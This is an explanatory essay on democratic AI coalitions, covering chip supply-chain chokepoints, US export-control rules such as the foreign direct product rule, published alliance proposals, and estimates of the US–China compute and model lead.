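# Democratic alliances and coalition strategies for AI

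## What an AI coalition is and what AI is built from

An AI coalition is a standing arrangement in which several states coordinate their policy on artificial intelligence, or on the inputs that AI needs, whether or not a treaty binds them. States look for partners because none of them makes everything that advanced AI requires. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that one country may have the engineers who design a chip, a second the equipment that produces it and a third the harbour it leaves from, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. Any one of those countries could delay the chip.

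Since 2019, officials and researchers have proposed that democracies act together on AI, usually with China in mind as the rival, and many partial arrangements now exist. What such a group can achieve depends first on who controls each step of AI production, and then on what the law allows a government to do with that control.

### From minerals to the model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train one by using many thousands of specialised chips together to run an enormous number of calculations on text, images and other data. The computing power these chips supply is called compute, and most coalition policy so far concerns compute or the things needed to make it.

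The supply chain starts with minerals. Chips need very pure silicon and small amounts of metals such as gallium and germanium, and the motors and magnets in factory equipment need rare earths. Many countries mine these materials, but China dominates the refining, so ore mined elsewhere may still pass through a Chinese plant. Refining is therefore a chokepoint, a step that so few firms or countries control that they can deny it to others. Most proposed coalitions regard China, which controls this chokepoint, as their rival.

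Chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. *AI Chip Supply Chain*, an industry map by the campaign group PauseAI, lists their price as about $200 million each. ASML depends on Zeiss in Germany for optics. Chip factories also need machines that deposit thin layers of material, etch them away and inspect the result. The leading suppliers of these include Applied Materials and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms also dominate the supply of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography.

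Chip design is mostly American. Nvidia leads it, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists two other US companies, Cadence and Synopsys, among the dominant suppliers at this stage. Both sell the software engineers use to lay out chips. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. TSMC, which operates mainly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

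A processor without fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate HBM production, and Micron of the United States is the third supplier. The memory and processor are then joined in a step called packaging. In TSMC's method, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries signals between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip supply from late 2024 to early 2025. Packaging also limits how much a new factory can do for a country's independence. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC now makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona, but that they still go to Taiwan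 for packaging.

Finished chips go into data centres, where American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. These centres need transformers, cooling equipment and other goods from around the world, and the credit insurer Atradius says tariffs, export controls and transport bottlenecks can interrupt the supply. They also need a lot of electricity, and China has the advantage there because it adds power stations and transmission lines faster than its competitors.

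Researchers are harder to assign to one country. The United States employs more leading AI researchers than any other country, but many of them grew up and took their first degrees in China, India or Europe, and they can move again. No government has as much control over AI researchers as the Dutch government has over EUV machines.

The last component is the model itself, where American companies lead, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run it, and a customer on another continent can use it over a network without having either. Customs officers can't count copies of a file the way they can count lithography machines, which is a large part of why governments have put their controls on chips and tools.

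### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell or send a listed good, technology or service abroad. Each country writes its own. The American system, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department, has the widest reach.

An exporter first checks the control list, where BIS gives every controlled item a code. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090. The exporter then looks up the destination, because licence requirements vary by the group BIS has placed a country in. The group that matters most for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

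If the sale needs a licence, officials decide whether to grant it under a review policy that can change while the list stays the same. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from the first policy to the second. Two governments in a coalition can therefore have identical lists and still allow quite different sales.

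Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, even if the chips are delivered to a third country. BIS repeated this in guidance of May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarised in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

A company in Shanghai could still use American chips without importing them by paying a Malaysian data centre for time on them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence to supply data centres abroad that provide significant amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia,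 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Buyers in those five countries with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends US export controls to certain goods that foreign firms make abroad. Controls that covered only goods leaving the United States would be of limited use, since TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. The FDPR covers goods made directly from specified US technology or software, and goods made in a plant where some essential piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology or software. It is a group of rules rather than a single one. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table from August of that year, lists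 ten, for targets that include Russia, Iran and Chinese supercomputers. In December 2024 BIS added more, aimed at advanced chipmaking. Each rule restricts foreign products that depend on American inputs from reaching particular destinations or customers.

A hypothetical shipment shows how the rule for AI chips applies. A German firm designs an AI chip and pays a foundry in Taiwan to make a thousand of them. No American owns either firm, and the chips will never pass through the United States. Under the November 2024 text of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the first test is whether the product qualifies. The chip has to be on the list, and this one is powerful enough to fall under 3A090. It also has to be either a direct product of listed US technology or software, or made in a plant where some essential piece of equipment is. Testing equipment counts as essential, so one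 American-designed tester on the production line is enough. An advanced foundry without any such machine would be hard to find.

The second test concerns where the seller knows the chips are going. Here are three possible buyers:

| Buyer of the thousand chips | Does the FDPR apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai | Yes | China is in group D:5 |
| A German-owned carmaker in Munich | No | Neither the place nor the owner is in a listed group |
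| The Munich branch of a Shanghai company | Yes | The parent's headquarters are in group D:5 |

A "yes" means only that US law covers the chips, not that the seller needs a licence. BIS notes that some covered sales need none and others qualify for an exception. But sales of chips this powerful do need a licence when the buyer or its parent company is Chinese. Unless an exception applies, the German firm must ask the US government for permission to send a Taiwanese-made chip to an address in Munich.

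Allied governments have mixed feelings about the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which lets the United States control a partner's exports without the partner's agreement. The rule works only as long as foreign factories keep using American inputs. The alternative is for each government to put the same items on its own control list and enforce the list through its own customs service and courts. That requires persuading each government, and a forum in which to do it.

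### The forms a coalition can take

A treaty alliance binds its members most firmly, under international law and usually after a vote in each parliament, but only to what the text contains. The North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, obliges members to help any member that comes under armed attack, though each decides for itself what action is necessary. It does not oblige them to withhold chipmaking machines from any buyer. Negotiating and ratifying a new treaty with such a duty would take years, while the list of chips worth controlling changes almost every year.

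A joint institution has its own staff, its own budget and sometimes its own legal powers. CERN, the European physics laboratory, collects yearly contributions from its member states and runs machines that none of them would have paid for alone. The European Union also makes law that binds its members, including a common list of goods that need an export licence. National authorities grant or refuse the licences, however, so the Dutch government decides whether an ASML machine can be exported. A joint institution can hold members to payments and procedures within its mandate, but it is slow to set up and change, and it cannot easily act outside that mandate.

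Small informal groups give up legal force for speed. In the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which had no treaty and depended entirely on its members' continued willingness to cooperate. Members agreed on the lists unanimously, so one objection could block a change, and each member applied the lists under its own law. Helberg presented informality as a strength when he called Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains, "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

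A bilateral memorandum records what two governments intend to do together. It can specify details such as which agency will share which test results with which counterpart, and officials can finish one in months. Governments normally word these documents to create no legal obligation, so a later government can drop one without breaking any law. A memorandum also places no duty on a third country that sells the same goods.

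Joint declarations are the easiest agreements to sign and require the least of their signatories. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, undertook to protect them, and proposed five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted no immediate trade restrictions. They also gained no protection from one another's restrictions. Singapore was one of the ten, and within a day of the signing the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had released the rule that put it on a list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. A declaration can still be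 worth having because it gives officials an agreed vocabulary and a reason to meet again, but it is weak evidence that any signatory will refuse a sale.

### Denying, building and setting rules

A coalition of any form can do three things. It can deny rivals inputs, as the United States and some of its allies do with chipmaking tools. It can build jointly, pooling money, factories, data centres or researchers to make something the members lack. And it can set rules, meaning common standards, tests or principles for how companies develop and sell AI.

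These jobs call for different members. Denial needs every country that makes the item or a close substitute, and few others, because a single producer that keeps selling can undo the others' restrictions. Joint building needs partners that can contribute capital, electricity, land or skills, and it can proceed without countries that have none of these. Rules gain force as more countries adopt them, because companies would rather meet one standard across thirty markets than thirty different ones, so a large and varied membership helps.

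The three jobs of denying, building and setting rules also create conflicts for the same members. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica meeting, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported. Helberg told the meeting that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. Five months later, the San Francisco signatories committed to guarding sensitive technologies against hostile acquisition. Their five proposed working groups cover all three jobs: policy frameworks that favour innovation, the use of AI across the economy, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security and resilience. Partners may expect a country that joined for the investment to turn away Chinese customers, while a country that joined to restrict China may end up sharing plans with governments it would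 not trust with the technology. These conflicts raise the question of whether one group can do all three jobs or each job needs its own coalition.

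## Deciding what the coalition is for

Most of the plans published since 2019 give one group all three jobs: denying, building and setting rules. The plans differ on how much AI matters. Those published up to 2022 mostly treat it as one of many technologies. Several published since 2024 are designed around AI systems so capable that whoever holds them could dominate everyone else, so they call for different members and much harsher penalties.

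### The technology alliances of 2019 to 2022

The early proposals grew out of a dispute about mobile networks. The United States banned equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei from its 5G networks and pressed its allies to do the same. Many resisted, because no other supplier offered a complete network as cheaply. According to *Common Code* (2020), a report from the Center for a New American Security, former US officials were already calling for a "Tech 10", and in 2020 Britain proposed a "Democracy 10" to deal with 5G and other technologies.

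Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine developed the idea further that October in their Foreign Affairs article *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020). Their proposed "T-12" consisted of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. They modeled it on the G7, which began in 1973 as a meeting of four finance ministers in the White House library. Cohen and Fontaine wanted leaders or ministers to meet regularly, with companies taking part, but without a treaty or a large secretariat. They hoped the group would have about 20 members within five years.

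CNAS, where Fontaine was chief executive, published its own plan eight days later with a different list of members. It dropped Finland, Sweden, India and Israel and added Italy, the Netherlands and the European Union. The EU would be a core member without a vote. The other ten would have one vote each and decide by consensus, again without a treaty. Heads of state would meet once a year and senior officials every quarter.

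Both agendas were long. Cohen and Fontaine started with sharing information on supply chains and agreeing on rules for facial recognition, and went on to a digital dollar and a joint doctrine for deterring cyberattacks. CNAS wanted a consortium to build chip factories, matching export controls on chipmaking tools, a fund for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, and common norms for surveillance technology. None of its 13 recommendations would penalize a member that keeps selling what the others have agreed to withhold.

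AI became central to coalition proposals in 2021, when the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, published its final report. The report recommended an Emerging Technology Coalition that would coordinate policy and investment against authoritarian uses of technology and offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. Within the coalition, an International Digital Democracy Initiative would align members' foreign aid for AI. NSCAI's earlier *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* contained a looser "Coalition of Coalitions" strategy, under which the United States would pursue its goals through several groupings at once.

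In *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022), Jain and Kroenig returned to the idea of a single alliance. Governments had by then begun to cooperate through the G7, the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and a new US-EU council, but Jain and Kroenig thought each covered too few countries or too few technologies. Their alliance would do joint research, limit China's access through common export controls and investment screening, and write norms for everything from AI to hypersonic missiles.

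### Coalitions built around very advanced AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took the name from a then-forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. The democracies would first gain a clear lead in "powerful AI", even if only a temporary one, by securing their supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking tools from their adversaries. They would then use that lead to achieve military superiority while offering more and more countries a share of AI's benefits in return for support. He hoped that even their rivals would eventually prefer this offer to continued competition. Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) that no humans would win such a race.

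Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies. He returned to the plan in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. His case for denial depends on both estimates. If powerful AI took fifteen years to arrive, export controls would give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and China would have time to finish it.

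In the January essay, Amodei would also forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, because a government with these tools needs few people's help to repress the rest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, repeated that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments and that they have little time to secure that lead.

The fullest version came in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, defend one another, reject AI-powered repression and coordinate their response to lost jobs. The coalition would start with democracies that already agree and later admit others that meet its standards. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs,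 so it is unclear who would decide that a member had broken the ban on repression, or what would happen next. Amodei has a commercial interest in the plan because his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, though in the same essay he calls for mandatory testing that would bind Anthropic.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, began from the risk of catastrophe instead. O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at OpenAI, asked members for three commitments:

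- **Safety regulation.** Each state makes frontier developers on its territory meet common standards, aimed only at dangers on a global scale, such as help with engineering a pathogen. It finds the developers by monitoring the largest users of compute.
- **Benefit-sharing.** The states that gain most from AI pay for programmes that help the others. These could include subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash.
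- **Nonproliferation.** Members use export controls and security rules to stop outsiders from building or stealing high-risk systems.

The commitments support one another. Sharing compensates poorer members for accepting regulation, and nonproliferation stops a country outside the agreement from using weaker rules to attract developers. A central body would issue the standards and each state would write them into its own law, since O'Keefe doubted that governments would let an international regulator run their AI industries. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A state that didn't comply could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier chips and software.

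O'Keefe acknowledged several unsolved problems. A country could take its share of chips and model weights and then leave. Governments might regulate companies strictly but exempt their own military projects. The body would need a sizeable budget, which arms control bodies have often struggled to get. The plan would also be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip supply and didn't join, so he left open whether members had to be democracies.

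Two weeks later, Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024), in *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, discussed whether the plan was feasible given geopolitical turbulence and a stalled Congress. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) made a closely related proposal that would apply the penalty from the start, barring a state from importing advanced chips until an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

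| Proposal | Main purpose | Members | Machinery and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Fontaine's T-12 | Regain the initiative from autocracies across technology | 12 named states, about 20 later | Informal meetings, no penalties |
| CNAS technology alliance | Secure supply chains, protect and set norms for technology | 10 states, plus the EU without a vote | Consensus, no treaty |
| NSCAI coalition | Promote democratic uses of AI and rival Chinese infrastructure | US allies and partners | Coordinated policy, investment and aid |
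| Jain and Kroenig's alliance | Keep the democracies' technological edge | Leading democracies in North America, Europe and the Indo-Pacific | Joint research, common export controls and screening |
| Amodei's coalition | Lead in powerful AI and contain autocracies | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Access to chips as the reward, no central authority |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Prevent catastrophe and share the gains | Most states that accept all three commitments | Inspection, peer review, expulsion and loss of chips |

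### What governments built

No government has set up any of these alliances as designed. A year after the T-12 article, its follow-up in Le Grand Continent, *Unite technodemocracies* (2021), welcomed a G7 statement on AI and a new NATO technology fund, but noted that the leading technology democracies still had no common forum. Governments had instead chosen smaller groups with narrower tasks.

The most ambitious effort was the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which the two sides launched in June 2021 with ten working groups. It dealt with AI standards, chip supply, export controls and investment screening. The council produced a joint roadmap on AI risk and a system for the two sides to warn each other of chip shortages, and the contacts officials made through it helped them align sanctions on Russia in 2022. It didn't settle the argument over how Europe regulates American technology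 companies. Ministers met for the sixth time in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024 and did not meet again before Donald Trump returned to office.

By July 2026 the EU and the United States were starting over on a technology dialogue. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that an EU delegation was in the United States to work out what the dialogue should cover, how often it should meet and at what level. The EU was also still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Most of these plans assume free exchange between allies, but one of America's closest partners had neither a working forum nor assured access to a leading model.

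In 2022, the United States proposed the "Chip 4", a group that would bring it together with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In theory, the four were an excellent fit because together they covered chip design, materials, memory and foundries. But South Korea's memory makers had large factories in China and sold much of their output there, and Beijing objected to the group. Senior officials first met by video in February 2023 to discuss making supply chains more resilient. They announced no joint controls or investment, and the supply-chain work has since moved to Pax Silica. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve 'Pax Silica' Through AI* lists Japan and South Korea among its first partners, but not Taiwan.

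Governments acted on one of the main recommendations in *Common Code* without forming an alliance. In early 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, getting further with a single task than larger groups with broader aims had.

### Europe, disagreement and a divided world

Steven Feldstein anticipated some of this weeks after the 2020 US election. In *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that authority over most digital issues in Europe had passed from national capitals to the EU, so a T-12 that invited only two or three European states would leave out the body that makes the rules. Cohen and Fontaine had deliberately left out the EU to keep things simple, while CNAS had proposed giving it a seat without a vote.

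Who should represent Europe depends on the task. A coalition needs the EU if it wants common rules for AI products, because the EU legislates on them, but it needs the Dutch government if it wants to stop the sale of a lithography machine. The Trade and Technology Council's European partner was the EU, so the Council was suited to setting product rules but not to blocking such a sale.

Feldstein also doubted that democracies agreed enough to act together. Europe and the United States differed on privacy, data and platform regulation, and Americans disagreed among themselves on the same questions. Cohen and Fontaine had accepted that members would quarrel, for example about an Israeli company that sold phone spyware to autocracies, but thought a forum would help them narrow their differences. The Observer Research Foundation's *The case for an alliance of techno democracies* proposed that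 members think of their dependence on one another as shared sovereignty. That is a lot to ask of a government whose partner may change its policy after an election. The council's record is closer to Feldstein's view, since it achieved technical cooperation but left the big disputes unresolved.

Others feared that an alliance would split the world's technology in two. IE University described democracies and autocracies as already competing for coalition members on either side of a "splintering internet", and Webster and Sherman, in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism*, urged democracies not to give up on an open internet. Cohen and Fontaine replied that failing to cooperate would do more harm than any backlash, and that the T-12 could still work with autocracies on issues such as AI safety. Jain and Kroenig proposed a second track, in which the allies would agree among themselves before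 negotiating global norms with China and Russia. These approaches might keep rules and standards from splitting, but they do little about hardware, because a coalition that withholds chips gives its rival a strong reason to make its own.

### Testing a plan against its purpose

Feldstein warned that officials have limited time, and that a group formed both to hold back China's technology and to spread democratic norms would probably do neither well. This is the simplest objection, and it has held up best. A planner can guard against that failure by writing down one result the coalition must achieve, then checking whether the proposed members, budget and enforcement could achieve it.

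If the goal is to stop China from buying advanced chipmaking tools, the coalition must include every country that makes them. Cohen and Fontaine wanted controls on these tools eventually, but they left the Netherlands for a possible later round, while Finland and India would add very little to this effort. Trust between countries is also a poor guide to choosing members. A strategy of control, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described it, implies a small club of US allies that would certainly include the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), but none of these four makes leading-edge AI chips or EUV machines.

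The budget for such a ban is modest, mostly for licensing staff and investigators, unless members agree to compensate firms for lost sales. Enforcement is much harder, because O'Keefe's threat of expulsion would deter a country that needs to buy chips but not one that makes chipmaking tools, such as the Netherlands, which could sell to whomever it liked once expelled. None of the plans explains how to restrain the United States, which has relaxed its own licensing policy for some chips bound for China.

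A coalition formed to build a jointly owned chip factory can be small, but its members must pay for the factory. CNAS estimated in 2020 that one plant would cost $10 billion to $20 billion. A serious plan would have to specify how much each member contributes and who gets the chips in a shortage. Ten governments deciding by consensus could spend years just choosing a site.

Preventing an AI-assisted pandemic requires almost the opposite membership. Ryan (2026) argues against Amodei's plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, saying that a pathogen would not stop at the coalition's borders, that inspectors need access to dangerous sites outside friendly countries too, and that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan is a little unfair to call the coalition closed, because Amodei wants it to expand to the whole world if possible. But preventing a pandemic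 would require China to take part early, and China has little reason to admit inspectors from a group that exists partly to deny it chips. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he made an exception for biological weapons because he thinks dictatorships fear such attacks too.

His June plan includes all these aims, along with mutual defence and jobs. A government that adopted it would probably end up running several groups with overlapping members, much as the US commission's interim report suggested in 2020.

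## Counting what the members bring against China

Most of these plans assume that the democracies are ahead of China in AI. Checking this means comparing very different chips, which analysts mostly do in H100-equivalents (H100e). This unit expresses a chip's calculating speed as a multiple of that of the H100, a processor Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e and Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, which probably makes China look stronger than it is, because Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

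Analysts also have to decide which country to credit with a cluster's compute. The Chinese company ByteDance uses a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American firm Oracle. Analysts would count those chips as Malaysia's if they went by location, but as China's if they went by user.

### Adding up the bloc

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which counts compute by location, puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. America's allies host at most the other 18%, which also includes the Gulf states, Malaysia and everyone else.

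In the table, "allies" means the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The table combines Epoch AI's shares, MacroPolo's estimate that TSMC makes 90% of advanced chips, and the notable language models of 2025 listed in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). The electricity row compares total generation in 2024.

| Input | US alone | US and allies | Allies without the US | Whole group without Taiwan | China |
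|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022 | 72% | 72–90% | At most 18% | 72–90% | About 10% |
| Advanced chip production | Small | Over 90% | About 90% | About 10%, plus TSMC's plants abroad | Small, and a generation or more behind |
| EUV machine production | None | All | All | All | None |
| HBM production | Third-largest supplier | Nearly all | Most | Nearly all | Small but growing |
| Notable language models, 2025 | 104 | 121 | 17 | 121 | 62 |
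| Electricity (China = 1) | Under 0.5 | About 1 | Just over 0.5 | About 1 | 1 |

The United States alone has about seven times China's compute, and its allies can raise that to nine times at most. They add even less to the training of leading models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute used for that training. The allies' contribution is the ability to make more chips.

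Without the United States, the other members would still have Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese foundries, but they would have few chip designs of their own to manufacture. American firms account for 85% of chip design, according to MacroPolo. Without Taiwan, the group's existing data centres would keep running, but its supply of new chips would shrink to a fraction of its current level.

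The gap is wider in 2026 production than in installed stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would come to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM. Huawei's foundry, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use.

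Money and researchers are harder to divide by country. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that the United States and China have a large share of the world's top AI researchers, compute and investment. This suggests that allies would add only modestly to any of the three.

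Estimates of China's total compute differ mostly in how they treat chips that China uses but does not host. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Of the 2.8 million, Chinese firms made about 904,000, bought 460,000 legally abroad, smuggled in 452,000 and rented just over a million in other countries. The total is 14% of the world's 20 million H100e. Without the rented chips, China's share is 9%, very close to Epoch AI's figure.

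An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States 75% of supercomputer performance and China 15%. The two studies cover different machines, so the drop from 15% to 10% is poor evidence that China's share is shrinking. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because China discloses little.

### What members can pool

Governments can pool money fairly easily, but pooling chips means going without them elsewhere. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build, so sending a processor to a shared European data centre leaves one fewer for other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of these projects, so a minister who wanted to commit their chips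 to a common project would have to persuade the owners first.

The compute of competing companies is much harder to add together. Google alone has about 5 million H100e according to Epoch AI, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. But Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of them has a reason to give its chips to the others for a joint model. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute goes to something other than frontier development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He takes seriously the possibility that China could pool its chips while the United States could not.

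Electricity can't be added up across borders either. Spare hydropower in Norway can't supply a data centre in Virginia, and a coalition can use it only by building in Norway, under Norwegian law. The electricity row in the table therefore overstates what the group has. Classification also limits how much research members can share. An American laboratory can't show the results of a secret project to a Japanese engineer who lacks clearance, so members will duplicate some research.

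Allies also cannot count on access to American models. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off all foreign access to its two best models, though it later lifted the restriction.

### From a ratio to a number of months

A ratio of compute is easier to judge as a lead in time. The calculation needs two numbers, the ratio and the time that capacity takes to double:

lead in months = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

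If growth has been steady, the result is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. It does not predict when the follower will catch up, or whether it will.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

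Fourteen is about 3.8 doublings. If capacity doubles every nine months, the lead is roughly 34 months.

That estimate is probably too long. The nine-month figure comes from Juniewicz and You, who measured the chips sold worldwide each quarter in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the lead is about 27 months. Comparing dates is simpler and requires no growth rate. In August 2024 the record holder was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached 81,000 in August 2026, according to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, so it was two years behind.

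The estimate for Horinger is uncertain. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which would make Colossus 2 between 8 and 31 times as large. With the nine-month doubling time, the lead could be anywhere from 27 to 45 months.

Even an exact figure for Horinger would be little help in estimating China's compute as a whole. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it, and Horinger had only about 11% of Huawei's 910C chips by August. China may also have larger sites that nobody outside the country has measured, since Epoch AI's site data cover only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A country can also spread a great deal of compute over many mid-sized buildings. The size of its largest site matters mainly for training a single very large model in one place.

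National totals are a better basis for estimating the lead. Dividing the American share of 72% by China's 10% gives a ratio of 7.2, or about 2.8 doublings. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's installed AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which makes the American lead 20 months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives slower growth of 2.6-fold for the latest year, and at that rate the lead is 25 months. Counting the chips China rents abroad raises its share to 14% and cuts the lead to between 16 and 20 months. A planner would do better to assume a hardware lead of one and a half to two years than one of nearly three.

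### Why China's models are closer than its chips

The lead in models is even shorter. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that American labs are six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

Algorithmic progress explains much of the difference. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and a rival can use a known method without buying more chips. Suppose methods become three times as efficient every year, Chinese labs learn them immediately, and hardware grows 2.6-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 7.8-fold a year, and a 7.2-fold gap amounts to a lead of slightly less than 12 months. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between individual labs, the lead is about seven months. The threefold figure is only an illustration,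 but any steady gain in efficiency that both sides share will shorten the lead.

Chinese labs learn many methods quickly because researchers publish papers and code, and some developers release model weights that anyone can download and study. The leading American companies disclose less, but even news that an approach has worked helps competitors decide what to try.

Copying from a model's outputs, known as distillation, saves more work. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, getting some of the results of expensive research for the price of the queries. Ahmed names a crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures on Chinese labs. If the crackdown works, the gap in models should widen towards the gap in chips, which would help show how much copying has mattered. Parrack warns that the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets could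 wipe out much of the American lead overnight.

Chinese labs also have more good hardware than one would expect from the export rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Customs records are consistent with smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

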